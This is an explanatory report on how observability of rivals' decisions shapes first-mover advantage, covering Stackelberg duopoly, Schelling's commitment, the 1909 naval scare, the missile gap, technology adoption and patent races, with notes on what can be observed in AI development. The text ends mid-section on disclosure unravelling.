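# Observability of Rivals' Decisions and First-Mover Advantage in Technology Races

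## Why moving first helps only if the rival sees the move

In game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, a first-mover advantage is the extra payoff a player gets from moving first rather than at the same time as everyone else. Economists have studied it since the 1930s, at first for firms that share a market and later for patent races, arms races and the development of artificial intelligence. The advantage comes from the rival's reaction. A firm that builds a large factory gains if its rival sees it and builds a small one. If the rival doesn't know about the factory, it builds what it would have built anyway, and the first firm is left with too much capacity. The value of moving first therefore depends on observability, meaning how well, how often, how soon and at what cost rivals can see each other's decisions.

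### Best responses, equilibrium and the order of play

A game consists of players, the actions each can take, and a payoff to each player for every combination of actions. A player's best response is the action that gives it the highest payoff against a given choice by the others. A Nash equilibrium is a combination of actions in which every player's action is a best response to the others' actions. *Learning from Schelling's Strategy of Conflict* (Myerson, 2009) gives the basic reason to focus on Nash equilibria. If all the players expected some other outcome, at least one of them would do better by departing from it, so they could not all go on expecting it.

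Turocy and von Stengel (2003), in *Game Theory*, illustrate this with an internet provider that chooses high or low quality and a customer who chooses whether to buy. If the customer buys, high quality gives each side 2, while low quality gives the provider 3 and the customer 0. If she does not buy, she gets 1, and the provider gets 1 with low quality or 0 with high. The provider therefore does better with low quality whatever the customer does. The customer can work this out, so she does not buy, and both get 1.

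The outcome changes if the provider chooses first and the customer sees the quality before she decides. Backward induction solves such a game by finding the last mover's best reply in each situation she might face, then the earlier mover's best choice given those replies. The customer would buy high quality and refuse low, so the provider gets 2 from high quality and 1 from low, and it picks high. Both sides gain, even though the payoffs to each combination of choices are the same as before. If the provider moves first but the customer cannot see its choice, both sides get 1 again, because she is in the same position as if they had decided at the same moment.

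High and low quality are pure strategies, meaning definite actions. Some games have no stable pair of pure strategies. Turocy and von Stengel's example is a software vendor that can inspect a customer, who can either comply with the licence or cheat. The vendor loses 1 if it inspects an honest customer. If the customer cheats undetected, the customer gains 10 and the vendor loses 10; if an inspection uncovers the cheating, the customer loses 90 and the vendor loses 6. If the vendor always inspected, the customer would comply and the inspections would be a waste, but if it never inspected, the customer would cheat. The equilibrium is in mixed strategies, in which each player picks an action at random with fixed probabilities. The vendor inspects one time in ten, which makes the average gain from cheating zero (0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 90). The customer cheats one time in five, and the vendor loses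 2 on average.

The vendor can do much better by committing in advance to inspect slightly more often than one time in ten. The customer then always complies, and the average loss falls to about 0.1. *On Stackelberg Mixed Strategies* (2017) treats this power to commit to probabilities as a stronger advantage than the power to commit to a single action. Committing to probabilities also requires more of the observer, because the customer has to know the inspection rate, and one visit from an inspector reveals very little about it.

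### The leader and the follower

Antoine Cournot described in 1838 a duopoly, a market with two sellers, in which both choose their output at the same time. In 1934 the German economist Heinrich von Stackelberg changed the order. One firm, the leader, sets its output; the other, the follower, sees it and then sets its own. Turocy and von Stengel work the case of two makers of memory chips. With output in millions of chips and no costs, the price is

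price = 12 − q1 − q2

Firm 2's profit is q2 × (12 − q1 − q2). For any q1, this is largest at q2 = 6 − q1/2, which is firm 2's best response. Firm 2 therefore makes one fewer unit for every two extra units that firm 1 makes. Firm 1's best response has the same form. If the firms choose simultaneously, both equations must hold, which happens only when each firm makes 4 units. The price is then 4 and each firm earns 16.

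If firm 1 moves first and firm 2 sees the move, firm 1 can count on the reply 6 − q1/2. Its profit is then q1 × (6 − q1/2), which is largest at q1 = 6. Firm 2 replies with 3, the price drops to 3, and the profits are 18 and 9. If firm 2 could not see the move and firm 1 knew this, each would earn 16, so seeing the move gains firm 1 2 and loses firm 2 7. Firm 2 would therefore benefit from committing not to look, but such a promise is hard to believe, because once firm 1 has moved, firm 2 does better by looking if it can.

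If firm 2's output were fixed at 3, firm 1's best response would be to make 4.5 rather than 6, which would raise its profit from 18 to 20.25. (Turocy and von Stengel allow only a few output levels, so in their version the leader would cut to 4 and earn 20.) The leader still makes 6 because the follower sees that output and cuts its own to 3.

If firm 2 can't see firm 1's output, that reason disappears. Firm 1 may announce an output of 6, but if firm 2 believed the announcement and made 3, firm 1 would secretly make 4.5 instead. Firm 2 can foresee this, and its best response to 4.5 is 3.75. Firm 1's best response to that is 4.125, and continuing this way, the outputs converge to 4 each. Making 6 in secret doesn't help firm 1 either. Firm 2 expects firm 1 to make 4, so it also makes 4. The price then falls to 2, and firm 1 earns 12 instead of the 16 it would have earned by making 4.

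| Situation | Output of firm 1 | Output of firm 2 | Price | Profit of firm 1 | Profit of firm 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both choose at once | 4 | 4 | 4 | 16 | 16 |
| Firm 1 moves first and firm 2 sees it | 6 | 3 | 3 | 18 | 9 |
| Firm 2 makes 3, firm 1 secretly cuts back | 4.5 | 3 | 4.5 | 20.25 | 13.5 |
| Firm 1 makes 6 unseen, firm 2 expects 4 | 6 | 4 | 2 | 12 | 8 |

### Commitment

The leader's 18 depends on the follower seeing the move and on the leader being unable to take it back. A commitment is a choice that its maker cannot undo before the rival responds. The American economist Thomas Schelling examined what commitment requires in *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956), later a chapter of *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), and argued that the power to constrain an adversary may rest on the power to bind oneself.

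In Schelling's example, a house is worth $20,000 to a buyer who would like to pay $16,000. Telling the seller that $16,000 is the limit achieves little, because the seller knows the buyer would pay more. But suppose the buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party, forfeiting $5,000 if the price exceeds $16,000. Any higher price would then cost the buyer more than $21,000 in total, which is more than the house is worth, so the seller can take $16,000 or lose the sale. This works only if the seller knows about the bet. Otherwise, Schelling wrote, it is "a needless surrender of flexibility". The bet also fails if the seller can find the third party and pay a small sum to have it cancelled.

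A commitment can also fail if the rival learns of it too late. Schelling imagined two people bargaining by letter, where an offer binds its writer when signed but reaches the other side only later. If each signs before the other's letter arrives, they are bound to incompatible positions and there is no sale. Similarly, in the duopoly, if each firm believes it is the leader and commits to 6, total output is 12 and the price is zero. Schelling also noticed that a party known to be out of reach of messages may have the upper hand, because news of the other side's commitment can't deter it. Such a party is best placed when the other side can still learn of its commitment.

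According to Myerson, Schelling's work changed game theory. Much of the field in the 1950s studied what coalitions of players could secure together, and the standard practice of reducing a game to a single table of strategies tended to hide questions of timing and information. Schelling's examples depended on both. John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten, who later developed much of the theory of games with hidden information and sequential moves, acknowledged his influence.

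### When it is better to move second

In the chip market, when one firm produces more, the other wants to produce less. Economists call such choices strategic substitutes. When more from one side makes the other want to do more, the choices are strategic complements. In *Multimarket Oligopoly*, by Bulow, Geanakoplos and Klemperer, this distinction determines whether aggressive play in one market strategically helps or harms a firm in another.

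Esther Gal-Or showed in 1985 that between two identical players, the first mover earns more if the follower's best response slopes downward, and the second mover earns more if it slopes upward, as Chuman (2010) recounts in *Comparing Cournot and Stackelberg Duopoly*. Price competition is the standard example of an upward slope. Van Damme and Hurkens (2004), in *Endogenous price leadership*, study two firms with similar but not identical products, each of which sells more when its rival charges more. As a numerical example of their model, suppose that neither firm has costs and that each sells 12 units, minus its own price, plus half its rival's price. If they set prices at the same time, both charge 8 and earn 64. If one moves first, it charges about 8.57, knowing that the follower will raise its price too, and the follower charges about 8.14. The leader then earns about 64.3, while the follower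 earns about 66.3 because it slightly undercuts the leader.

The leader still does better than under simultaneous choice, so it still wants its price to be visible, but both firms would rather follow. Stackelberg himself pointed out that when two firms want the same role, there may be no stable arrangement. Van Damme and Hurkens conclude that the firm with lower costs ends up leading, because waiting is riskier for it. In *Follower payoffs in symmetric duopoly games*, von Stengel (2010) proves that in a broad class of symmetric duopolies, the follower earns either more than the leader or less than it would have earned under simultaneous choice.

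Chuman describes an exception to the simple rule. When marginal costs fall as output grows, the follower's response can slope downward so steeply that each firm earns more by choosing simultaneously than by leading or following. In games of pure opposition, such as rock-paper-scissors, a player who visibly commits to one action loses.

In a technology race, a competitor that sees its rival spend heavily on research may give up or speed up, and it is not obvious which. If it gives up, efforts are substitutes, and the first mover gains by visibly spending more. If it speeds up, efforts are complements. In that case, if each side is harmed by the other's speed, the first mover gains by visibly holding back, much as a price leader gains by visibly charging more.

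### A lead is something else

A lead is how far one competitor is ahead of another, in capability or in time. It can be valuable even if rivals don't see it, because a company whose product is ready six months early can sell it without competition until they catch up. People in business often use "first-mover advantage" to include this benefit, along with loyal customers and early experience. In this report, the term means only the benefit that comes from changing what the rival does.

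Being ahead in a race and moving first are separate things. A laboratory that is secretly six months ahead has no first-mover advantage, because its rivals plan as if the gap did not exist. A laboratory that is behind can still move first, for instance by signing a public and irrevocable contract for a very large computing centre. The words "leader" and "follower" are ambiguous in the same way. In a game they refer to the order of moves, but in a race they refer to who is ahead, so the competitor ahead in the race may well be the follower in the game.

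### Four ways in which observation falls short

Stackelberg's follower sees the leader's output perfectly, every time, at once and for free. Real rivals rarely do, and the shortfall takes different forms.

With noisy observation, the follower always gets a signal of the leader's move, but the signal is sometimes wrong. Firm 1 might be reported to have made 6 units when it actually made 4, and firm 2 cannot tell whether the report is correct. Kyle Bagwell showed in 1995 that even slight noise can wipe out the leader's advantage in pure strategies.

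Occasional observation is different because the follower knows when it has not seen the leader's move. With probability p it sees the move correctly; otherwise it sees nothing and relies on what it expects the leader to do. In the chip market, the leader's output then lies between 4 and 6, depending on p.

A follower may also have to pay to observe the leader's move. If it already feels sure that the leader has made 6, it expects to learn nothing by looking and has no reason to pay. But a leader that expects no one to look has every reason to cut back to 4.5.

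Finally, the detection lag is the time between a rival's decision and others learning of it. Moving first helps only if this lag is short enough for the news to arrive before the follower has to commit. If firm 2 gets perfectly accurate news after it has fixed its output at 4, firm 1 gains no more than if firm 2 had heard nothing.

### What there is to see in AI development

The only thing to observe in the duopoly is a quantity, but a company or government watching a rival develop AI may want to know several quite different things.

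One possible first move is to start a training run, the long computation on a large number of chips that produces a new model. A run starts on a definite date and uses up money and computing time that the developer cannot get back. But it commits the developer only partially, because the developer can stop it halfway. A rival who knows that a run has begun also learns little about how good the resulting model will be.

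An internal model is one that only its developer uses. Its capability is a condition rather than an act, and even the developer has to estimate it by testing, so an outsider's knowledge of it is likely to be noisy as well as late. This capability may also be what a rival most needs to know about, because an internal model can speed up its developer's research before any customer uses it.

Deployment, the release of a model to customers or the public, is the easiest move for a rival to see, since customers have to know about a product to use it. But a rival that watches only deployments learns of a capability when the developer chooses to release it, which may be long after the developer first had it.

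A decision to stop is the hardest to show, because a rival that sees no training run cannot easily tell whether the developer has halted or the rival has failed to find the run. Stopping is also a weak commitment, because it is easy to reverse as long as the chips and the staff remain in place. Yet a developer that slows down hoping its rival will do the same needs the rival to see it, just as the internet provider needed a customer who could check the quality before she bought.

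## Two arms races in which governments misjudged what a rival was building, 1908 to 1961

A country gains nothing by building weapons slowly if its rival thinks it is building them fast. This happened to Germany in 1909 and to the Soviet Union around 1960. Each time, a rival government feared far more weapons than existed and ordered more of its own. Secrecy clearly contributed, but admirals, generals and politicians also had their own reasons for wanting the weapons, and historians disagree about how much each cause mattered.

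### The British naval scare

In 1906 Britain launched HMS *Dreadnought*, a battleship that made all earlier designs obsolete. This cancelled Britain's advantage in older ships, as Sandhaus notes in *Britain and the German Naval Threat, 1908-1910*, and Germany soon began building dreadnoughts too, on a published timetable. Germany's Fleet Laws fixed the size of its fleet years ahead, so a British minister could read parliament the totals for 1920, including 38 battleships and 20 armoured cruisers (Hansard, 1910). British planners used the timetable to work out how many dreadnoughts Germany would have in any given year, and expected it to have at most 13 in the spring of 1912.

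In the autumn of 1908 the Admiralty, the ministry in charge of the Royal Navy, stopped trusting Germany's timetable for ordering battleships. *Intelligence Information and the 1909 Naval Scare* (Seligmann, 2010) reconstructs what the Admiralty knew at the time. On 13 October a Berlin newspaper reported that the German navy had already assigned to shipyards two battleships that it was not due to order until April 1909. Captain Herbert Heath, the naval attaché at the British embassy, confirmed the story and then reported that the yards were collecting material. In February 1909 Trevor Dawson, a former naval officer and an executive at the arms firm Vickers, went to the Schichau yard in Danzig. The yard refused to let him in, so he walked out onto the ice in front of it and saw work under way on the keel of a large battleship.

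Germany's early start on two ships caused a panic only because British attachés had been reporting for years on the growth of German shipyards and of the Krupp works, which made heavy guns and their mountings, the slowest part of a dreadnought to produce. By July 1908 the director of naval intelligence, Captain Slade, believed that Germany would soon be able to lay down eight or nine battleships a year. The Admiralty put Britain's maximum at six. If the ships Germany began early were also finished early, it might have 17 dreadnoughts by the spring of 1912, or even 21, against Britain's 18. Reginald McKenna, the minister for the navy, told the House of Commons in March 1909 that Britain no longer knew how fast Germany was building, as The Spectator (1909) reported.

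Britain had ordered only two dreadnoughts the year before. The Admiralty now asked for six and then for eight, and several of its admirals signalled that they would resign if the government ignored them. David Lloyd George and Winston Churchill led the ministers who wanted to spend less. After months of argument, the cabinet agreed to order four ships at once and four more if necessary, and it eventually ordered all eight. The next year's naval budget was £40.6 million, which McKenna himself called gigantic, according to Hansard.

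The German fleet turned out smaller than the British had feared. Germany had ten dreadnoughts in the spring of 1912, fewer than even the published timetable had led the British to expect, and it did not reach 21 until after the First World War had begun.

Yet the reports of early orders were correct. Admiral Tirpitz, who ran the German navy ministry, admitted in March 1909 that he had promised two contracts ahead of time. He said he had done so to get a better price, and that he still expected delivery 36 months after the official date. Neither ship entered service early. The Admiralty misjudged how fast German yards could build. Slade thought they could finish a battleship in little more than two years, when they took 36 to 40 months. He had plenty of reports about new workshops, but the Admiralty's surviving papers contain very little about the German navy's hasty design changes or the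 near-monopoly that kept delivering armour plate late. The detection lag was therefore short, but the Admiralty miscalculated from the orders what Germany would have in 1912.

### Did secrecy cause the British orders?

Lloyd George dismissed the intelligence as contractors' gossip, and several historians have been nearly as sceptical. A. J. A. Morris thought the fear rested on assumption and suspicion. Nicholas Lambert has argued more generally that the Admiralty exploited public alarm about Germany to get money.

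Seligmann replies that the people involved believed what they said. McKenna had opposed naval spending when he took the job, and he risked his career by changing sides. One admiral gave the same figures, 17 and 21, in a private letter to a colleague. As late as 1913 the navy's internal papers still listed the early contracts as fact. This is good evidence of sincerity, but it does not rule out that interests played a part. When H. H. Mulliner, an arms manufacturer, warned the Admiralty about Krupp, it wanted confirmation from an unprejudiced source before relying on him, because he stood to profit from new orders. Yet it trusted Dawson, although Vickers also stood to profit.

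Hidden information probably explains some of the eight ships but not all. Admiral Fisher, the navy's professional head, told the king's secretary that he would not accept four, which suggests Britain might have ordered about four without the scare. It is less clear that a better view of German shipyards would have helped. If Heath had got into the Danzig yard in early 1909, he would have seen a battleship begun ahead of schedule, just as he suspected, but he would have had to keep going back to learn that it was progressing slowly.

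In 1909 the British foreign secretary, Sir Edward Grey, proposed that Britain and Germany let each other's naval attachés see their warships under construction, much as Soviet-American treaties such as START later provided for inspections of missiles. Germany declined. The two governments discussed exchanging naval information again in 1910 and 1911, and Germany accepted the idea in principle, but they never agreed on terms and the talks lapsed in 1912. An exchange might not have satisfied London. Gerald Spicer, a clerk at the Foreign Office, wrote that the important point was what the Germans could do "when the need arises", and a tour of Germany's excellent shipyards would have done little to reassure Britain about that.

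### The missile gap

In August 1957 the Soviet Union tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), a rocket that could carry a nuclear warhead to the United States. In October it launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. By the end of the year, American intelligence agencies forecast that the Soviets could have 500 ICBMs ready for use by the end of 1962, or a year sooner if they rushed. The United States planned to have 65 by 1961. Officials feared that a surprise attack could destroy most American bombers on the ground and leave the country unable to retaliate.

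The journalist Fred Kaplan, in a chapter reprinted by Bird and Bird in *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, traces the figure of 500 to an earlier mistake. In the mid-1950s the Air Force predicted about 500 Soviet long-range bombers, partly because it calculated that the Soviets would need that many to hit their American targets. CIA economists then studied the tail numbers on photographed aircraft and found that the factory made them in batches of five, not ten as the Air Force had assumed. A forecast of 500 missiles then replaced the forecast of 500 bombers.

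By 1960 the agencies disagreed openly. *Closing the Missile Gap* (Parkinson and Potter, 2011), a declassified CIA history, compares the forecasts with the number of Soviet launchers that later analysis established. The table adds the figures from the revised estimate of September 1961.

| Forecast of Soviet ICBM launchers | Mid-1961 | Mid-1962 | Mid-1963 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence community, February 1960 | 140–200 | 250–350 | 350–450 |
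| Air Force, February 1960 | 185 | 385 | 640 |
| Majority view, June 1961 | 50–100 | 100–200 | 150–300 |
| Majority view, September 1961 | 10–25 (in September) | no figure | 75–125 |
| Air Force, September 1961 | about 50 | about 100 | about 250 |
| Actual number | 4 | 38 | 91 |

The first Soviet ICBM was reliable but huge, and its fuel could not stay in the missile for long. Soviet leaders chose to deploy very few and wait for a smaller model. American analysts didn't know about this decision. They saw continued tests of the big missile and concluded that the Soviets would deploy it widely.

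Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, encouraged the mistake by announcing in February 1959 that his country had organised mass production of ICBMs. At the John F. Kennedy Presidential Library's *50th Anniversary of the Missile Gap Controversy*, the historian Timothy Naftali said that Khrushchev was bluffing because he knew he was behind and feared that the Americans would take advantage of it. John Prados added that the Soviets had a spy on the staff of the American Joint Chiefs with access to the intelligence estimates, so Khrushchev could find out what Washington believed. Khrushchev's fear had some basis. The American Prospect (1994) published a record of a July 1961 White House meeting and took it to show that some Air Force and CIA leaders expected the United States to have enough superiority by late 1963 for a successful first strike.

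In the chip market, a firm that convinced its rival it had made 6 units would gain, because the rival would cut its own output. Khrushchev may have hoped his boasts would make the United States similarly cautious, but they helped the Americans who wanted more missiles.

### What the satellites showed

Even before the satellites, there were clues that the Soviet missile force was smaller than feared. By August 1959 the Soviets had carried out 25 ICBM tests, fewer than the 30 to 40 that a panel of American experts had expected. CIA analysts also calculated that a force of 500 missiles might require up to 500,000 construction workers, and they found no trace of such an effort. The Air Force answered that the missiles must be in places nobody had photographed. This was hard to refute because the U-2, a high-altitude spy plane, had covered only part of the country, and its flights over the Soviet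 Union ended when the Soviets shot one down on 1 May 1960. Settling the argument required showing that the missiles were absent from nearly everywhere they could plausibly be.

In August 1960 the CIA's Corona satellite programme returned its first film. It held more usable photography of the Soviet Union than all 24 U-2 flights together, according to Bird and Bird. Over the next year the satellites found several missile complexes and ruled out many suspected ones. In the spring of 1961 Oleg Penkovskiy, a Soviet colonel spying for the CIA and the British, reported that the missile gap was a hoax.

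The revised estimate of 21 September 1961, in the Office of the Historian's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961), put the Soviet force at 10 to 25 launchers. The agencies expected no marked increase for some months and judged that they had good coverage of more than half of the areas where ICBMs were most likely to be. Their figure for 1961 was still too high, but their range for mid-1963 included the true number. The photographs narrowed the disagreement, but the Air Force still dissented.

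### Why the United States kept building

President Kennedy took office in January 1961. While the official forecasts still ran into the hundreds, he tripled the rate at which the country built Polaris missile submarines and doubled its capacity to produce Minuteman, a new ICBM. By 1967 the United States had 1,000 Minuteman launchers and another 656 launchers on Polaris submarines, according to *Mutual Deterrence*, a speech by Robert McNamara, secretary of defense since 1961 (McNamara, 1967).

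Fear of a missile gap may well explain Kennedy's first increases, but it can't easily explain the final total. Both programmes were under way before the scare, according to *The Cuban Missile Crisis at 60*, and nearly all the missiles went into place after September 1961, when the government's own estimates no longer showed a gap.

Kaplan puts much of the blame on the armed services. In 1960 the Army and Navy forecast about 50 Soviet ICBMs for mid-1961 and the Air Force about 200, from much the same evidence. The Air Force wanted thousands of missiles, and the other two services were competing with it for money. According to Gresham, General Thomas Power, who commanded the Air Force's bombers and missiles, pressed for some 10,000 Minuteman missiles, ten times as many as the country built. Industry was involved too, since the man who told Senator Stuart Symington that the CIA was undercounting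 Soviet tests worked for the company that made the Atlas missile.

Party politics had the same effect. Kennedy had campaigned on the missile gap, and the Arms Control Association's *The Missile Gap Myth and Its Progeny* recounts that he chose to believe the Air Force's numbers. Richard Nixon, his opponent in 1960, couldn't rebut him without exposing American spying, according to the National Park Service's *The Kennedy Administration and the First Minuteman Deployment*. Intelligence did little to calm the public debate as long as the government had to keep its source secret.

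Service interests explain why the Air Force's forecasts were the highest, but not why the CIA, which had no missiles to buy, also expected at least 140 launchers when there were four. Kaplan argues that almost everyone in American intelligence assumed the Soviets wanted the means to strike first, and a handful of missiles made no sense on that assumption. Interests and assumptions raised the estimates, and the lack of photographs allowed the errors to persist.

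Better intelligence may have limited the build-up, but it did not stop it. Bird and Bird credit the September estimate with giving the government a basis for reorganising weapons purchases in 1962 and 1963. In 1967 McNamara conceded that the United States would not have needed so large an arsenal if it had known more about planned Soviet forces. Satellite photographs can show how many launchers exist, but not how many a government has decided to build next. McNamara also held that security required planning for "a worst plausible case", and an exact count of current missiles does little to make that case less severe.

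The Soviets then began to catch up. In a memorandum to President Johnson written before that speech, McNamara expected them to have 600 to 700 launchers in fiscal year 1968, more than the 514 to 582 that American intelligence had forecast in 1965. This time the forecast was too low, although the United States had been observing the Soviet Union by satellite for years.

### How far two cases can go

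Secrecy, service interests, party politics and real hostility were all present in both arms races. Historians cannot tell how many ships or missiles each factor added, because there is no version of 1909 with open shipyards, or of the 1960s without satellites, to compare against. The two episodes are also well known because governments overestimated their rivals. When secrecy leads a government to underestimate a rival and build less, there is no panic for historians to study, so famous scares give a one-sided picture of the effects of hidden building.

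In both cases, rivals also responded to a feared increase with an increase of their own. The British government believed that losing control of the North Sea could mean invasion or starvation, so it could not give up, whereas a company that falls behind in a patent race can stop spending.

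## Patent races: what firms do when they can see, or hide, progress

A firm that can quit a race or delay joining it will decide partly on what it sees its rivals doing. In the early 1980s economists worked out the consequences for two kinds of contest. In one, firms decide when to adopt a technology that anyone can buy. In the other, they race to invent something that only one of them can patent. Being observed raised the first mover's profit in the chip market from 16 to 18, but in these contests it can also eliminate all the gain a firm hoped to make by being early.

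### Fixed dates and visible dates

Reinganum (1981), in *On the diffusion of new technology*, studied two identical firms that learn of a cost-saving technology at the same time. Adoption gets cheaper over time, but the first firm to adopt takes business from the other. Each firm picks its adoption date at the start and keeps to it. Hoppe (2002), in *The Timing of New Technology Adoption*, points out that this amounts to assuming that neither firm ever learns of its rival's adoption.

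Suppose each of two firms earns nothing before it adopts, 10 a year while it is the only adopter, and 4 a year once both have adopted. Adoption costs 100 today, the cost falls continuously at 10% a year, and the interest rate is also 10%. The payoff formulas below follow *Clustering in N-Player Preemption Games* (Argenziano and Schmidt-Dengler, 2014).

Let x be the value today of receiving 1 at the moment of adoption, t years from now, so that x = e^(−0.1t). An income of 10 a year for ever from that moment is worth 100x today, and an income of 4 a year is worth 40x. By then the cost has fallen to 100x, and because the firm pays it late, it amounts to only 100x² in today's money. Writing x1 for the first adopter and x2 for the second:

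value to the first adopter = 100(x1 − x2) + 40x2 − 100x1²

value to the second adopter = 40x2 − 100x2²

The second adopter does best at x2 = 0.2, which means adopting after 16.1 years, for a value of 8 − 4 = 4. The first adopter does best at x1 = 0.5, or 6.9 years, for a value of 30 + 8 − 25 = 13. Each firm should adopt when a year's earnings match what it would save by waiting another year. Waiting a year saves about a fifth of the current cost, half of it from the falling price and half from interest, so a firm that would earn 10 a year should adopt when the cost reaches 50, and a firm that would earn 4 should adopt when it reaches 20.

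The second adopter can't get the first adopter's 13 by moving earlier. If it adopted just before 6.9 years, its rival would still adopt on schedule a moment later, and the early start would be worth 40 × 0.5 − 25 = −5. Both firms therefore keep to their dates. *Market Structure and the Diffusion of New Technology* (Reinganum, 1981) shows that the same staggered pattern appears with any number of identical firms.

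Fudenberg and Tirole (1985), in *Preemption and Rent Equalization in the Adoption of New Technology*, let each firm see what the other has done and change its plans. Now a firm that jumps in just before 6.9 years gets nearly 13, because the rival sees that it has lost first place and puts off its own adoption until 16.1 years. But the rival can work this out too and jump in slightly earlier still. This rush to get in before a rival is called preemption, and it goes on until being first is worth no more than being second. In the example, that means

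100x1 − 12 − 100x1² = 4

The solutions are x1 = 0.8 and x1 = 0.2. The second is the late adopter's own date, so the first adoption comes at x1 = 0.8, after 2.2 years, when the cost is still 80. The first adopter's value is 60 + 8 − 64 = 4, the same as the second adopter's. Economists call this rent equalization.

| | First adoption | Second adoption | Value to the first | Value to the second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
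| Firms fix their dates in advance | 6.9 years, at a cost of 50 | 16.1 years, at a cost of 20 | 13 | 4 |
| Each firm sees the other and reacts | 2.2 years, at a cost of 80 | 16.1 years, at a cost of 20 | 4 | 4 |

When firms can observe each other's decisions, the first adopter is 9 worse off and the second is no better off. The first adopter pays 64 in today's money instead of 25, an increase of 39, but its extra years as the only adopter bring in just 30. Customers may benefit because one firm uses the better technology almost five years sooner, but the example doesn't include any benefit to them.

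A visible commitment would protect the early adopter's profit. If one firm could publicly bind itself at the start to adopt at 6.9 years whatever happened, its rival's best response would be to wait until 16.1 years, and the first firm would keep its profit of 13. Without such a commitment, the rival sees only that nobody has adopted yet, which gives it a reason to go first.

There is little empirical evidence of preemption. Hoppe cites Genesove's study of American newspapers deciding whether to install offset presses between 1964 and 1967. In towns where one of two newspapers had closed, the survivor was less likely to adopt the new presses. This fits preemption, but a town that has lost a newspaper may also be a poor place to invest in printing.

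### What slows the rush

The firms in the example earn nothing until they adopt, so they have no profits to protect by waiting. If two firms already earn good profits with the old technology, and adoption mainly takes business from the other firm, adopting first may gain a firm little. Fudenberg and Tirole show that both firms may then wait and adopt together at a late date. Observation helps sustain this delay, because each firm knows that if it adopted early, the other would see it and soon follow, and both would have paid a high price for very little.

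A third firm can also weaken the race to be first. Suppose that a sole adopter still earns 10 a year, but each of two adopters earns 7 and each of three earns only 2. No firm wants to be third, so firms compete hard to be second, which brings the second adoption forward to about 5.1 years. To be the sole adopter for a while, a firm would have to pay to adopt even earlier, and the extra 3 a year doesn't justify the cost, so the first two firms adopt together. Argenziano and Schmidt-Dengler show that such clusters form whenever the profits of successive adopters are close enough.

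Firms also rush less when they know less about each other. According to Hoppe, when firms are unsure of a rival's ability to innovate, the first adoption comes later and the firms keep part of the profit that preemption would otherwise destroy.

Firms may wait for each other instead of racing to be first when the second can learn from the first one's experience. Hoppe describes a model in which the technology may prove worthless and the first adoption reveals whether it works. With the numbers above, the firms race to be first only if the chance of success is more than 64%. At 60%, the first adopter waits about 12 years and expects a value of 1.8, while the second expects 2.4. *Strategic Investment under Uncertainty with First- and Second-mover Advantages* (Dai, Jiang and Wang, 2023) finds similar delays when the second firm can enter a market more cheaply. If the saving is large enough,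 each firm would rather go second, and entry comes much later than is efficient.

### How late news keeps a patent race going

In a patent race, coming second may be worth nothing. Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed for a patent on the telephone on the same day, and Bell won it. IPWatchdog's *How Patent Races Impact Innovation* (2020) describes research that found such races are common.

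*Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* (Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues, 1983) begins with two firms that research at the same fixed pace. The more experience a firm has, the more likely it is to make the discovery at any moment. Each firm sees whether the other is still working, and a firm that stops cannot re-enter. The patent is worth enough to cover one firm's research costs but not both firms'.

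In this race, a head start of a single day makes the other firm quit immediately. If both continued, the leader would be the first to gain enough experience to make continuing profitable even against an active rival. It would then never stop, so the follower would eventually have to quit. Both firms can foresee this, so the follower saves its money by quitting at the start. It does so even if its chance of winning is almost as good as the leader's, because it has no prospect of becoming the favourite.

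This changes when firms learn late what their rivals have done. In another of their models, a firm needs a certain number of research steps to get the patent. In each period it can take no steps, one step, or two steps at more than double the cost of one, and it learns what its rival did only after the period ends. Suppose the patent is worth 100, one step costs 5, and two steps cost 20. Firm A needs one more step and firm B needs two. If both finish in the same period, the patent goes to the firm that has done more research in total, and a coin toss settles a tie.

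If A could see B speeding up and respond in time, B would have no reason to try. It would quit, and A would take its last step at leisure and net 95. With the lag, A can't relax like this, because B might take two steps at once and draw level. But if A always took two steps to be safe, B would quit and A would have wasted 15. The equilibrium is therefore in mixed strategies:

- A takes one step with a probability of 40% and two steps otherwise. B's sprint is then worth 0.4 × 50 − 20 = 0 on average, the same as quitting.
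- B sprints with a probability of 30% and quits otherwise. A then expects 80 either way, since two steps bring 100 − 20 and one step brings 0.7 × 100 + 0.3 × 50 − 5.

The lag leaves A 15 worse off and B no better off on average, although B draws level 12% of the time. Earlier in a race, a firm that catches up this way may then overtake its rival, which Fudenberg and colleagues call leapfrogging.

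Even when firms learn of each other's progress with a lag, a firm two or more steps behind gives up because it can't close the gap with one unseen burst of work. The lead needed to end the race therefore depends on the length of the lag. When Fudenberg and colleagues halve the lag, the largest gap at which the firm behind still competes also halves. As the lag approaches zero, any lead is enough to end the race. They allow that the firm behind can expect a profit if the lag is long enough and the timing of discovery is uncertain enough.

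Visibility therefore helps the leading firm in this patent race, although it hurt the first adopter in the earlier example. In that example, the firms start level, and each can see that no one has adopted yet. In the patent race, one firm already has a lead, and seeing its rival's work in time lets it defend that lead without spending much.

Luck can also keep the trailing firm in the race. If firms must make a preliminary discovery before they can work on the final one, the firm behind may stay in because it could make the preliminary discovery first. Fudenberg and colleagues assume that everyone hears of this discovery as soon as it is made. The news can make the other firm quit, even if it had been ahead until then.

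Christopher Harris and John Vickers reached similar conclusions using different models. In *Perfect Equilibrium in a Model of a Race* (1985), two firms take turns to advance towards a finishing line, and once one is far enough ahead, the other gives up. In *Racing with Uncertainty* (1987), progress is partly random, and the firm ahead works harder than the firm behind. Both work harder as the gap narrows. In all these models, a firm that drops out loses only the money it has spent, unlike in a race where one side's haste could cause a disaster for everyone.

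### When silence gives a firm away

If a visible lead makes a rival quit, the leader should want to show it. In separate 1981 papers, Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom explained why this incentive can force nearly everyone to reveal what they know, provided they can prove it.

Suppose a firm has completed between zero and four steps of research, and its rival thinks each number equally likely. The firm can prove how many steps it has completed, and it wants the rival to think it has completed as many as possible. If no firm revealed its progress, the rival would assume the average, which is two steps, so a firm with three or four would do better to reveal its number. The rival would then infer that a silent firm has completed zero, one or two steps, with an average of one, so a firm with two steps would also reveal its number. By the same reasoning, so would a firm with one step. Only a firm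 that has completed no steps stays silent, and the rival can infer its lack of progress from its silence. Economists call this process unravelling.

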